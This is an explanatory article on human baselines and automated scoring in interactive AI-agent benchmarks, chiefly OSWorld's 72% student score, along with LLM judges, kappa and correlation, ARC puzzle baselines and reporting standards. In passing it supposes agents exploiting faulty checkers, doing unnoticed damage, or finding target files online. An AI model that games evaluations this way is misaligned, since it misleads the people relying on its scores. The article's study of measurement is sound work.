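# Human baselines in benchmarks for interactive agents: measuring task difficulty and checking automated scores

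## Why interactive benchmarks need people

An interactive benchmark is a set of tasks in which an AI agent acts over many steps in an environment, or with a partner, that responds to its actions. The agent is usually a large language model (LLM) that acts through an interface such as a mouse and keyboard, a web browser, or a conversation. In older AI tests, a model answers a fixed list of questions and a program compares the answers with a key. A complete key is rarely possible for an interactive benchmark, because two agents can reach equally good results in quite different ways.

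Developers of interactive benchmarks ask people to attempt the same tasks as the agents and to judge what the agents did.

### One task from start to finish

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of ordinary computer use, with 369 tasks in common desktop software such as Chrome, the LibreOffice office suite and the image editor GIMP. The tasks run on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that testers can reset to a saved state before every attempt.

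OSWorld's documentation shows one task file in full. In it, the user wants the web page on the screen saved to the Desktop as a PDF, with the default file name and the margins set to none. Before the agent starts, a set-up script launches Chrome and opens the page, a blog post about AI agents.

The agent then receives the instruction and a screenshot of the whole desktop, sometimes with a text list of the buttons and fields on it. It replies with a line of code for an action, such as clicking at a certain point, typing some text or pressing Ctrl and P together. The virtual machine carries out the action and returns a new screenshot, and the agent picks its next action. A sensible run here would open the print dialogue, choose to save as PDF, find the margin setting, change it and save the file. The run ends when the agent issues the action DONE, or FAIL if it concludes that the task is impossible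 (30 of the 369 are impossible on purpose), or when it reaches the step limit, which Xie and colleagues set at 15. The recorded sequence of what the agent saw, reasoned and did is called its trajectory.

Scoring begins only after that. A scripted checker, a program that decides success by fixed rules, looks on the Desktop for a file with the expected name, makes its own PDF from the same web address, and compares the two. A match scores 1 and a failure 0, though some of OSWorld's checkers also give fractions for partial success. Epoch AI, a research group that inspected the benchmark task by task, notes that an agent isn't penalized for reaching the target state through unexpected actions. This is fair to inventive agents, but it also means the checker can miss much of what an agent does. Another OSWorld task asks the agent to delete the cookies that Amazon has saved. The check, in the simplified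 form that Xie and colleagues print, looks only for cookies from Amazon's domain, so an agent that deleted every cookie in the browser would pass too.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes what several other benchmarks check. WebArena, a set of website tasks, combines checks on the agent's answer, the web address and the page content. WorkArena, which covers office administration in the ServiceNow software, checks the records and fields that the task should have changed. AssistantBench gives agents a question to research on the open web and compares their answer with a reference answer.

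A scripted checker is cheap to run and gives the same verdict on the same evidence every time. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) points out that this consistency is no evidence that the verdicts are right, because the checker has no second rater to disagree with. Epoch AI found some OSWorld checkers that reject correct work and others that accept bad work. One task asks for hire cars available from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the checker requires noon on both days, which is not in the instruction. An agent that does what the user asked but leaves another time in the form fails. This is a false negative, a real success that the automated score records as a failure. In another task, the user finds the cells of a spreadsheet too big and wants to zoom out a little. The checker tests only whether the zoom level has gone down, so it gives a false positive when an agent shrinks the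 view to an unusable 10%.

### Tasks that leave no end state

A conversation leaves no file or database record for a script to check. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of social role-play in which two participants play characters with private goals. In one scenario, an antique chair is on sale for $100, and the buyer wants to pay $80 while the seller wants to get $90. If they agree on a price, a script could perhaps extract it from the text. It could hardly detect whether the buyer was rude, whether the seller stayed in character, or whether the haggling damaged a friendship, all of which SOTOPIA scores.

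Someone has to read the whole episode, meaning one complete conversation, and form an opinion of it. People can do this, but they are slow and have to be paid. The common substitute is an LLM judge, a large language model that reads a trajectory or an episode and gives a verdict or a score. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4 and gave it the same questions they gave their human raters.

Computer tasks also increasingly need LLM judges. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) has much longer tasks than the original OSWorld, and some require judgments such as whether an email suits its context. Scripts do the scoring wherever possible. LLM judges account for 11.53% of the total score and at most half the score on any one task. The developers accepted a judge's prompt only after it was consistently accurate on labelled examples, including wrong outcomes that resemble right ones. Such testing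 is necessary because, as Dong and colleagues put it, every additional judge is another measuring instrument that somebody must validate.

### Performers and judges

Performers are people who attempt the benchmark's tasks. Their success rates, scores, times or numbers of actions make up the human baseline. Judges are people who read or watch an attempt and rate it. Each verdict or rating is a human label, the reference for checking an automated score.

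The literature uses "human evaluation" both for people attempting tasks and for people rating performance. Xie and colleagues use the term for students attempting the tasks, whom they call annotators, while Zhou and colleagues use it for people rating episodes. SOTOPIA had people in both roles. Some played characters against GPT-4 or each other, and hired workers scored the conversations without knowing which characters a model had played.

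*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) calls an evaluation rigorous if it has both task validity and outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent succeeds at the task if and only if it has the ability in question. Outcome validity means that the benchmark records a success if and only if the agent succeeded. Performers mostly provide evidence about task validity, and judges provide evidence about outcome validity. If capable people cannot do a task, an agent's failure is weak evidence about its ability. Performers are less useful for ruling out shortcuts, since a person who does the task honestly may never notice one.

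The roles also overlap in practice, because a person or an automated checker has to score whoever attempts the task. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), where agents build AI applications for a simulated business user, two people attempted each task and were scored by the same procedure as the agents. This makes the comparison even-handed, but it also means that a checker that rejects valid solutions can lower the human baseline as well as the agents' scores.

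### What a human baseline is for

A human baseline can show that the tasks can be done, provide a reference point for scores, let researchers compare difficulty across tasks or benchmarks, and expose faulty tasks and checkers. One trial may serve all four uses, but they require different people and different amounts of data.

One success by anyone is enough to show that a task is possible. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) presents small game-like environments without instructions, in which the player must work out even the goal. Leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. That score alone could mean either that the test was broken or that it was hard. The foundation's trials rule out a broken test, since people could solve 100% of the environments, though each person did not necessarily solve them all. The developers of OSWorld 2.0 run a similar check while building the benchmark.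 Two independent annotators complete each task from beginning to end, and the developers drop tasks that remain infeasible or ambiguous.

When human results serve as a reference point for AI scores, it matters who the people were and how they worked. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that the model Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on the revised version of the original OSWorld. That score is hard to interpret without knowing that students scored about 72% on the original tasks, and even then the comparison is inexact because the tasks were revised. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) requires that people receive the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI system, and that they be a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Few trials come close to meeting these requirements. *AppSci-Bench* matched the conditions as closely as it could, including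 a soft limit of four hours, but its two participants per task could also use the coding assistant Claude Code, so its baseline measures the performance of a person working with an AI.

Some benchmarks go further and build the human result into the unit of measurement. ARC-AGI-3 counts actions. As *VISTA* (2026) gives the formula, the score for a completed level is

score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

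where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the upper median among first-time human players who finished the level (with an even number of players, the higher of the two middle values). If h is 20, an agent that takes 20 actions scores 1, and one that takes 40 scores 0.25. An unfinished level scores 0. AI GameStore, another game benchmark, scales each game so that the median human scores 100. On such scales the choice of performers moves every AI result. Had the people in ARC-AGI-3 needed 10% more actions, an agent's score on a completed level would be 21% higher, short of the maximum, for exactly the same play.

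Human success rates can show which of two benchmarks is harder only if similar people attempt both. Xie and colleagues gave the students who attempted OSWorld 100 tasks from WebArena under the same set-up. The students succeeded on 88% of them, a higher rate than on OSWorld, so OSWorld was harder for them. It may not be harder for agents, because the evidence on whether people and agents find the same tasks hard is mixed. In *AppSci-Bench*, the correlation between human and agent scores across tasks was about 0.81, while *OSWorld 2.0* found that tasks people find easy often remain hard for agents.

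Finding faults in tasks is the least visible use of human testers and possibly the most productive. When a competent person fails a task, or completes it but the checker marks it as failed, the developers have a reason to examine the task. For each OSWorld task, two team members who had not written it attempted it and reported unclear instructions, impossible steps and wrong verdicts. With later rounds, the checking took more than 400 hours, but it still missed many problems. Fifteen months after release, XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) described fixes for about 300 reported problems. One task asks for double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document but does not say what to do with the empty line between them, so both ways of treating it should count as correct. Two people can easily make the same choice on a point like this and never learn that the checker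 would reject the other one. Many agents, run many times, are more likely to make the other choice and reveal the fault.

### Measuring agreement with human labels

Suppose a person and a machine (a scripted checker or an LLM judge) each label 100 trajectories as successes or failures. The numbers are invented.

| | Person: success | Person: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine: success | 30 | 20 | 50 |
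| Machine: failure | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Measured against the person's verdicts, the machine's 100 verdicts include 20 false positives and 10 false negatives. Its precision, the share of its positive verdicts that are right, is 30 of 50, or 60%. Its recall, the share of true successes that it finds, is 30 of 40, or 75%. A strict checker tends to have high precision and low recall, and a lenient one tends to have the reverse. The agent's success rate is 50% by the machine's verdicts and 40% by the person's. If the machine had correctly marked 10 of its false positives as failures, both rates would be 40% and the headline score would look perfect, although 20 verdicts would still be wrong.

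The machine and the person agree on 70 of the 100 trajectories, but some of that agreement would occur by chance, and kappa corrects for this. If the machine assigned its 50 successes at random, it would match the person on an expected 20 successes and 30 failures, or 50% of trajectories. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which gives (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is at chance level.

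The correction matters most when one verdict dominates. If an agent fails 95 of 100 tasks and the automated scorer marks all 100 as failures, the scorer is right 95% of the time, yet its kappa and recall are both 0. A similar gap can appear between human raters. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of model reasoning about human rights cases, three annotators disagreed in only 11 of 240 cases about whether a reasoning step was present, yet the chance-corrected coefficients were between 0.09 and 0.14. A low kappa alongside high raw agreement does not necessarily mean the raters were careless, so it is best to report both figures.

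For scores on a scale, such as SOTOPIA's 0 to 10 for reaching a goal, researchers often report a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far two sets of scores rise and fall together. When several people rate the same item, software engineering researchers usually pool the ratings into a median or mean and compare the LLM judge with that, according to *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026). The correlation depends on who the raters were. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) compared one LLM judge's scores for 1,600 text summaries with the ratings of two panels. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowd workers, although the pooled ratings of both panels were reliable.

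Correlation also fails to show when one rater consistently scores higher than another. Suppose a person gives five episodes the scores 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and an LLM judge gives them 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10. The correlation is a perfect 1, even though each of the judge's scores is two points too high. Measures of absolute agreement detect this, which is why *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports one alongside the correlation for its nine human raters. A similar bias appeared in SOTOPIA, where GPT-4 more often gave the higher score when it differed from the human raters.

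How much harm the LLM judge's higher scores do depends on how the scores are used. If the judge adds the same two points for every agent, the ranking of agents doesn't change. But if a score of 7 counts as success, the five episodes include one success by the person's scores and three by the LLM judge's. And if people scored the human baseline while the LLM judge scored the agents, the comparison favors the agents by two points.

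## What OSWorld's human score of 72% measures

OSWorld's human baseline comes from one trial, which Xie and colleagues ran while they were still finishing the benchmark. People completed 72.36% of the tasks, and the best agent at the time completed 12.24%. The gap was so wide that details about the participants made little difference to the comparison. Agents now score above 80%, and one has passed 90%, so it has started to matter who the participants were and how many of their failures were their own mistakes rather than problems with the benchmark.

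### The trial

The people who performed the tasks were computer science majors with basic software skills. According to Xie and colleagues, they had not seen the tasks or used the software before. They had almost certainly used Chrome, one of the eight main applications, but GIMP and LibreOffice could plausibly have been new to them. For each of the 369 tasks, the researchers recorded the completion time and whether the result was correct.

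The students' median time on OSWorld tasks was 111.94 seconds, and a considerable number of tasks took 900 seconds or more. Epoch AI suspects that many of the long times come from people learning to use an unfamiliar program. On the 100 WebArena tasks that the students also attempted, their median time was 35.38 seconds. They succeeded on 88% of those tasks, compared with 72% on OSWorld. The 95% margin on this 16-point gap is about 8 points, so the gap is too large to attribute to chance.

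The paper gives success rates for five categories of task. Multiplying each human rate by the number of tasks in the category gives a whole number, allowing for rounding. The table shows these counts alongside the rates for GPT-4, the best agent in the paper.

| Category | Tasks | Human successes | Human rate | GPT-4 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 24 | 18 | 75.00% | 20.83% |
| Office (documents, spreadsheets, slides) | 117 | 84 | 71.79% | 3.58% |
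| Daily (browser, media player, email) | 78 | 55 | 70.51% | 25.64% |
| Professional (VS Code, GIMP) | 49 | 36 | 73.47% | 26.53% |
| Several applications together | 101 | 74 | 73.27% | 2.97% |
| All | 369 | 267 | 72.36% | 12.24% |

The human rates lie within 4.5 points of each other, while GPT-4's range from 3% to 27%. Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that people may approach the tasks quite differently from models. The contrast is real, but the evenness of the human rates is weak evidence for this. A single task changes the operating-system rate by four points, and chance alone would usually spread five groups of these sizes further apart, so the students' performance was probably less even than the table suggests.

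The students' success rate varied much more when the researchers sorted the tasks by how long people took. The students succeeded on 84.91% of the tasks that took under a minute, 81.08% of those that took one to three minutes, and 49.57% of those that took longer. Those rates correspond to 90 of 106 tasks, 120 of 148 and 57 of 115, which again add up to 267 of 369. More than half of the failures were in the slowest group. Since the three groups cover the whole benchmark, the times must include failed attempts, and some tasks may be in the slowest group only because somebody got stuck on them.

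### One scored attempt per task

The counts in every row of the table are whole numbers, which suggests one scored attempt per task. If several students had attempted each task and the researchers had averaged the results, some counts would probably be fractions. A rule that turned several attempts into a single verdict, such as a majority vote, would also produce whole numbers, but the paper's main text mentions no such rule.

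With 267 successes in 369 attempts, the usual 95% interval is

0.7236 ± 1.96 × √(0.7236 × 0.2764 / 369) = 0.7236 ± 0.046

or about 68% to 77%. The formula assumes that the 369 results are independent, which they would be if a different student had attempted each task. In practice a few students probably attempted many tasks each, and a skilled or careless student affects all of their own results. Suppose, purely for illustration, that nine students attempted 41 tasks each and that any two results from the same student had a correlation of 0.05. The variance would then be 1 + 40 × 0.05 = 3 times as large, and the margin would grow from 4.6 points to about 7.9. Nobody can do this calculation for the real trial from the main text, because it does not give the number of students.

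Because each task was attempted only once, we also can't tell why 28% of the attempts failed. At one extreme, any given student might have a 72% chance of completing each task. At the other, all students might complete the same 267 tasks and fail the same 102, perhaps because those tasks were faulty. Both would produce the published score. If a second student attempted every task and a success by either student counted, the combined score would be about 92% in the first case and still 72% in the second.

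### 102 unexplained failures

Xie and colleagues offer only scattered remarks on why people failed. They note that people often made careless mistakes in repetitive work, such as copying, pasting and batch-editing spreadsheets, and had trouble with tasks suited to a typed command, such as recording the processor's activity for 30 seconds or forcing a program to close. They don't say how many of the 102 failures had either cause. Epoch AI assumes that a mixture of ambiguous instructions, invalid tasks and too little motivation for the harder tasks caused the failures. That guess is reasonable, but no data from the trial support it.

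The main text also does not make clear whether OSWorld's scripted checkers or a person judged the students' results. If the checkers did, some of the 102 failures are probably false negatives.

The 30 deliberately impossible tasks also complicate the human score. The OSWorld paper does not report separately how people did on them, but its table shows that the students succeeded on 36 of the 49 professional tasks. Because 15 of those 49 are impossible, only 34 could be completed, so at least two of the successes must have come from correctly giving up. A student who gave up on an impossible task because they couldn't work out how to use GIMP would presumably have scored the same as one who knew that the feature didn't exist.

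The team also corrected faulty tasks during the human trial and the first agent runs, and the paper doesn't say whether students then repeated them. The 267 successes may therefore come from slightly different versions of the benchmark, some of which nobody can attempt any more.

### The repair of July 2025

A much larger revision, OSWorld-Verified, followed in July 2025, after XLANG Lab had about ten people work on it for roughly two months. Some of the faults had appeared because websites had changed. Some sites had begun to block automated visitors, and speedtest.net had removed the export function that one task relied on. Other faults had been there from the start. One set-up script pressed the down key eight times to put the cursor on the ninth line of a document, which worked only if the word processor had finished loading. The developers had also marked a task to change the VS Code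 background as impossible because they hadn't thought of using an extension.

Faults like these could have lowered the students' scores in 2024 as easily as they later lowered agents' scores. Most of the repairs that XLANG Lab describes make the checkers more tolerant. Some checkers now ignore dollar signs in a column of prices or accept a range of shades for a color. One task asks for two tables to be joined without saying what to do with the second header row, and its checker now gives full marks for any sensible treatment. Some document comparisons that used to be all or nothing now award partial credit. A few changes make tasks stricter, such as an instruction that now allows only GIMP's built-in features.

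Many of the complaints came from organizations that build agents, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and ByteDance. These organizations have a strong reason to report a checker that rejects their agents' correct work, and much less reason to report one that accepts bad work. For this reason too, work of the same quality probably earns a higher score on the repaired tasks, whether a person or an agent does it.

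Accounts differ on how much the tasks themselves changed. XLANG Lab writes that it mainly changed the checkers, to keep scores comparable, and rewrote instructions only when it had to. Epoch AI says the same release updated most of the instructions as well as the checkers, and that about 10% of the instructions have changed again since. If Epoch AI is right, agents in 2026 are reading rather different instructions from the ones the students read.

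XLANG Lab reported no new trial with people when it announced the repair of the tasks. It took the human score of about 72% from the original study and calculated that the best agent at the time, CoACT-1 at 60.76%, had reached 84.4% of human capability. That calculation divides a score on the repaired tasks by a score on the unrepaired ones. Xie and colleagues still quote 72.36% on the benchmark's website, which carries news from as late as June 2026, and they mention no retest there.

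The website also lets developers leave out eight tasks that need a Google Drive account, so many agent scores cover 361 tasks. This matters less, because the students' success rate on those 361 tasks was between 71.7% (if they succeeded on all eight of the others) and 74.0% (if they failed all eight).

### Inspecting the repaired tasks

The repair did not remove every fault. Epoch AI inspected a later version and judged that about 10% of the tasks had serious errors, a rate it considers normal for AI benchmarks. One inspector classified every task, and another gave a second opinion on a random sample. The published percentages are based on how often the two agreed. This evidence differs from a human trial because the inspectors were looking for faults, including checkers that accept bad work.

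Some of the errors are plain mistakes. One task asks for a median price, and the stored answer is 24.93 where the inspectors calculated 25.27. Another refers to an "IMDB Top 30 list" that they couldn't identify. In a third, a user complains that Chrome always opens funbrain.com and asks, "What should I do?" Someone who takes this literally would answer the question, but the checker checks for a change to the settings. These errors make a competent person fail, while others let incorrect work pass, as with the checker that accepts any reduction in zoom. The 10% therefore doesn't simply cap a perfect performer's score at 90%.

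Another 10% or so of the tasks depend on live websites. For one task, finding the cheapest New York hotel for next weekend, the checker looks for elements at exact positions in the code of a TripAdvisor page, so a redesign of the site would make the task unsolvable. On tasks like this, students tested in 2024 and an agent tested in 2026 may have faced quite different problems even if nobody has edited the instruction.

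The inspection also raises some doubt about what the tasks measure. Epoch AI found that about 15% of them need only a terminal, where a user types commands, and that scripts could replace much of the intended clicking in a further 30%. For example, filling the blank cells of a spreadsheet with the value above is tedious by hand but takes a few lines of Python. The checker gives full marks either way, which is fair if the benchmark is meant to measure getting things done on a computer, but a problem if the score is read as a measure of skill with windows, menus and a mouse. The students presumably did most of these tasks by hand, so on nearly half the benchmark a person and an agent can earn the same point with different skills.

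### Does the human score limit ambiguity?

Many of the instructions looked ambiguous to Epoch AI at first. One asks the agent to align "the first textbox" on each of three slides. "Align" could mean moving the box or moving the text inside it, and on two of the slides the boxes belong to groups, so "the first textbox" is also unclear. One of the two authors thought the task was fatally ambiguous, but the other made a best guess that matched what the developers had intended.

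Deciding how many tasks have ambiguous instructions is subjective, so Epoch AI uses the human score instead. It suggests that ambiguity affects no more than 28% of the tasks, because people completed 72%. That would follow only if everyone who met an ambiguous instruction failed, but people often guess right, as the second author did.

Let a be the share of tasks that are ambiguous, and g the chance that a person interprets an ambiguous task in the way the checker requires. Wrong guesses then cause failures on a share a × (1 − g) of the tasks, and this share can't exceed the total failure rate:

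a × (1 − g) ≤ 0.276, so a ≤ 0.276 / (1 − g)

If people never guess the meaning of an ambiguous instruction correctly, at most 28% of the tasks could be ambiguous. If they guess correctly half the time, the limit rises to 55%. If they guess correctly about 72% of the time, every task could be ambiguous and the students could still have scored 72%. The true share could also be far below 28%, since carelessness and faulty checkers must account for some of the failures. The trial supports only the conclusion that misunderstood instructions caused the students to fail no more than 28% of the tasks, and this applies only to the instructions before the repair.

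Epoch AI also observed that the better its authors knew the conventions for a kind of output, such as slides or code, the less likely they were to find a task fatally ambiguous. Students who were new to the software were therefore likely to have trouble guessing what the developers wanted. People who make slides for a living might have scored higher even if they were no faster with the mouse, and so might an agent whose model was trained on many office manuals.

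### When agents passed 72%

When agents overtook the human score depends on which runs count. The OSWorld team runs some agents itself and publishes the results as verified. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists those results as of August 7, 2026. Steel.dev's OSWorld leaderboard (2026), the source for the first row of the table below, also includes scores that developers report themselves.

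| Agent | Date | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSAgent | October 2025 | 76.26% | developer's own report |
| Agent S3 | December 2025 | 72.6% | verified; ten attempts per task, can run code |
| HIPPO Agent | February 2026 | 74.5% | verified; one attempt, can run code |
| Holo3 | April 2026 | 80.4% | verified; one attempt, no separate channel for code |
| Intelligence-Indeed Agent | July 2026 | 90.2% | verified; one attempt, can run code |
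| Claude Fable 5 | August 2026 | 86.0% | verified; one attempt, no separate channel for code |

Agent S3, the first verified system above 72.36%, beat the students by less than one task. It made ten attempts at each task and selected one of them. With a single attempt per task, it averaged 66.0% over five runs. The single-attempt figure is the fairer comparison because the students seem to have had one scored attempt. Agents first passed the human score with a single attempt per task in February 2026.

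The last column needs some caution too, because an agent with no separate channel for code can still open a terminal on the virtual machine and type commands. Epoch AI found that some models without code tools downloaded software packages for editing spreadsheets. The scores in those rows therefore measure more than clicking and reading the screen.

Other recent scores come from the models' developers. R&D World (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 78.7%. In October 2026, the highest score on Steel.dev's leaderboard was 86.1%, which Alibaba reported for Qwen3.8-Max. That leaderboard does not include the verified 90.2%, so the top score on OSWorld depends on which list is used.

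Small changes in the test set-up can move these numbers by more than the sampling error of the human score. According to its system card for Claude Mythos 5 (a developer's report of a model's test results), Anthropic fixed a fault in the tool that lets the model zoom in on the screen and raised the output limit per turn from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens, or word fragments. It then retested an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, and concluded that it had been underreporting that model's performance. The score rose from 79.6% to 85.4%, according to Steel.dev.

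Whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores above the human baseline depends on who ran the test. Its verified score is 72.1%, just below the students' score, while Anthropic's run with the revised set-up gave 78.5%.

### What a score above 72% establishes

A score of 73% or 75% is little evidence that an agent outperforms the students, because it lies inside their 68% to 77% interval. The leads in 2026 are larger. Claude Fable 5 is almost 14 points ahead, well beyond what sampling error alone would explain, even with the wider margin from the example of nine students.

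The repairs are the more serious alternative explanation. On 361 tasks, 86.0% is about 310 successes. The students had between 259 and 267 on those tasks, depending on how they did on the eight Google Drive tasks. For the students to match 86.0%, the repairs would have to turn about half of their failures into successes, or about two-thirds to match the Intelligence-Indeed Agent's 90.2%. With around 300 fixes to the benchmark, this is possible, but it would mean that most of what looked like human error in 2024 was caused by faults in the benchmark. More likely, the repairs account for part of the lead, and the best agents do complete more of these tasks than a computer science student who is new to the software.

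That is a real achievement, but a narrower one than being better than people at using a computer. The students were beginners with these programs, and might have improved with an hour's practice. The trial didn't include experts, such as accountants who work in spreadsheets all day or designers who know GIMP's menus well, who are the natural comparison for a company that wants an agent to do their work. Agents, by contrast, could be trained for the benchmark. OSWorld's tasks have been public since 2024, and the company behind OSAgent trained it on OSWorld's own virtual machines. Epoch AI points out that a model could also find the target files online, though Epoch knew of no agent that had done so.

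The comparison also covers only what the checkers test. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their checkers do little to detect unnecessary damage, so an agent could complete more tasks than the students while doing more damage. The tasks are also short. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on them but finished only 20.6% of the much longer tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, the computer-use benchmark Anthropic chose for its Claude Opus 5 system card.

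Near the top of the scale, the remaining faults in the tasks start to matter as much as the agents' abilities. An agent that scores 90% fails about 36 of the 361 tasks, roughly the number that Epoch AI considered seriously faulty. The two sets of tasks may differ, since some faults make a task easier. Even so, a further rise from 90% to 93% would be weak evidence of greater ability without a check of which tasks the agent had gained, because some of the gains could come from learning what a faulty checker accepts.

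Retesting people on the repaired tasks would answer much of this and would not take a great deal of work. If the slow third of the tasks took ten minutes each on average, one person could attempt the whole benchmark in about 25 hours. Ten beginners and ten experienced users, each attempting every task, would need around 500 hours, not much more than the 400 hours that Xie and colleagues spent on checking before release. The results would show which tasks everyone fails and which only beginners fail.

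## Surveys of reporting practice, and how design choices move the baseline

OSWorld's human trial leaves out details that now matter, but most benchmarks have no human trial at all. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed papers that introduce benchmarks for language models. They searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences by keyword, used GPT-4o mini to screen the results, and passed the remaining 522 to 29 expert reviewers, who kept 445. The reviewers recorded a human baseline in 146 cases and none in 305, a rate of 32.4%. (The two counts add up to slightly more than 445, possibly because a few papers have more than one entry.)

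Papers that include a human baseline often say little about it. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 101 papers on visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about images, and found a human baseline in 49. Of those 49 papers, 28 don't say how many people took part, only one states a time limit, and only one gives the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues point out that the trials may still have been careful, but readers can't tell.

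Neither sample is limited to interactive agents. Bean and colleagues' review includes a few interactive benchmarks, such as one with shopping tasks on a mock website, but gives no separate figure for them. Kang and colleagues' audit covers questions about images, with no environment to act in. The rate for interactive benchmarks could be lower because one task may take a person an hour. It could also be higher because developers need people to check that the tasks work.

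### What a report should disclose

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard for one kind of test: benchmarks of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. Developers publish such results in model reports, also called system cards. The standard covers the threat that a test addresses, its construction and grading, how testers got the best performance out of the model, the results, the baseline and the interpretation. For a human baseline, a report that earns full credit includes:

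- the number of participants, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, and any likely bias in the recruitment;
- their scores with a measure of uncertainty, and any differences between the test that people took and the test that the model took;
- how much time they had and how much they used, what resources they could consult, and how the developer motivated them.

All of this must appear in the model report, even if somebody else ran the trial. A developer without a human baseline must explain why, citing reasons such as cost or legal limits, and offer another reference point, such as thresholds agreed by a panel of experts. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a poor trial could get full marks if the report describes it honestly.

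*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the standard with three model reports from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partially by at least one report, and eight of those were met fully. Each report did much worse on any single test, with best results of 11 of 20 applicable criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Claude Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini. None of the three gave an example question or a full account of how testers had prompted and equipped the model.

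Reed and colleagues all helped write STREAM, and the three reports came out before it did. The reports were among the most detailed of their time, so the comparison probably makes the industry's reporting look better than it was then. It provides little evidence about reports in late 2026.

The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues made a much more informative comparison by adding published scores from human experts. Gemini was ahead on three of six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. But on the virology test, the experts had to find every correct answer in a list, while Gemini had to find only one. Reed and colleagues disclose this mismatch, which could have a large effect on the scores. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% when it had to pick one answer and 44% when it had to find them all, on slightly different sets of questions.

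### Same questions, different conditions

Kang and colleagues also measured how much testing conditions can change human scores. They took 960 questions from ten image benchmarks and reduced each to two possible answers. Every participant saw some images for 80 milliseconds and others for as long as they liked, and the question appeared before some images and after others. Online participants got 66.9% right when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds and the question came afterward, and 81.0% when they knew the question first and had unlimited time. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat people in the first condition and six did in the second.

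Benchmark developers are unlikely to show people an image for 80 milliseconds, so the range of baselines is narrower in practice. When people could look for as long as they wanted, seeing the question first raised their accuracy by 5.2 points, which could still reverse a close comparison with a model.

Tools may matter more. On V*, which tests finding small details in large images, the published human accuracy is 98.95%. Kang and colleagues' participants reached only 60.6% in their best condition, despite having just two answers to choose from. They viewed the images at a fixed size and couldn't zoom in, so some details may have been too small to see. In a computer-use benchmark, access to a search engine or a scripting language could matter as much. AppSci-Bench's participants had an AI coding assistant.

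### Average person, best person, or anyone

A human baseline can depend heavily on how researchers combine people's results, as it does for the ARC puzzles, the non-interactive predecessors of ARC-AGI-3. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People often quote two human results for the public evaluation set of the original puzzles. Crowd workers averaged 64%, but 99% of the puzzles were solved by at least one worker.

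Both come from *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and gave each worker five random puzzles. About ten workers tried each of the 400 puzzles in the set. Workers had up to three attempts per puzzle, and after each attempt they learned only whether it was right.

| Attempts allowed | Average success rate | Puzzles solved by at least one worker |
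|---|---|---|
| One | 47.8% | 95.8% |
| Two | 60.2% | 97.8% |
| Three | 64.2% | 98.8% |

The last row contains the quoted figures. A second attempt raised the average by more than 12 points, so a model with one attempt should be compared with the one-attempt average of 47.8%, not the three-attempt average of 64.2%. The three-attempt average is uncertain because about a quarter of the workers left before finishing. It would have been 55.9% if they had failed all their remaining puzzles and 68.9% if they had solved them all. LeGris and colleagues consider both extremes unrealistic.

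The last column measures something else. Nobody scored 98.8%, since nobody attempted more than a handful of the 400 puzzles. The figure combines the successes of hundreds of people, and it would rise if more people tried each puzzle. Suppose that every puzzle were equally hard and each worker had only a 30% chance of solving it. With ten workers per puzzle, the expected share solved by at least one of them would be

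1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 0.97

or 97%, even though most attempts failed. A figure near 100% is therefore good evidence that the puzzles can be solved and almost no evidence about how well a typical person does. LeGris and colleagues draw the same distinction. They describe the average as what a paid internet worker typically does at a given pay rate, and treat the other figure as evidence of what people can do in principle.

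ARC's leaderboard has used neither number for the original puzzles, instead listing a human score of 98%. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, an online analysis of these baselines, traces that score to one of two people who attempted all 100 puzzles in a private set. The other scored 97%, and little is known about either of them. The 34-point gap between the 98% score and the crowd workers' average could come from differences in ability, effort or the puzzles themselves.

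For the harder second version, ARC-AGI-2, the leaderboard lists people at 100%, which means that at least two people solved each task, or at least part of it, within two attempts. This figure is therefore not directly comparable with the earlier 98%. The analysis estimates from the developers' chart that, in one of the hidden test sets, about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each task solved it, an average of 53% at most. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning AI system scored 91.25% on another hidden set in the December 2026 results. That score is far above the 53% estimate for people but below the leaderboard's 100%.

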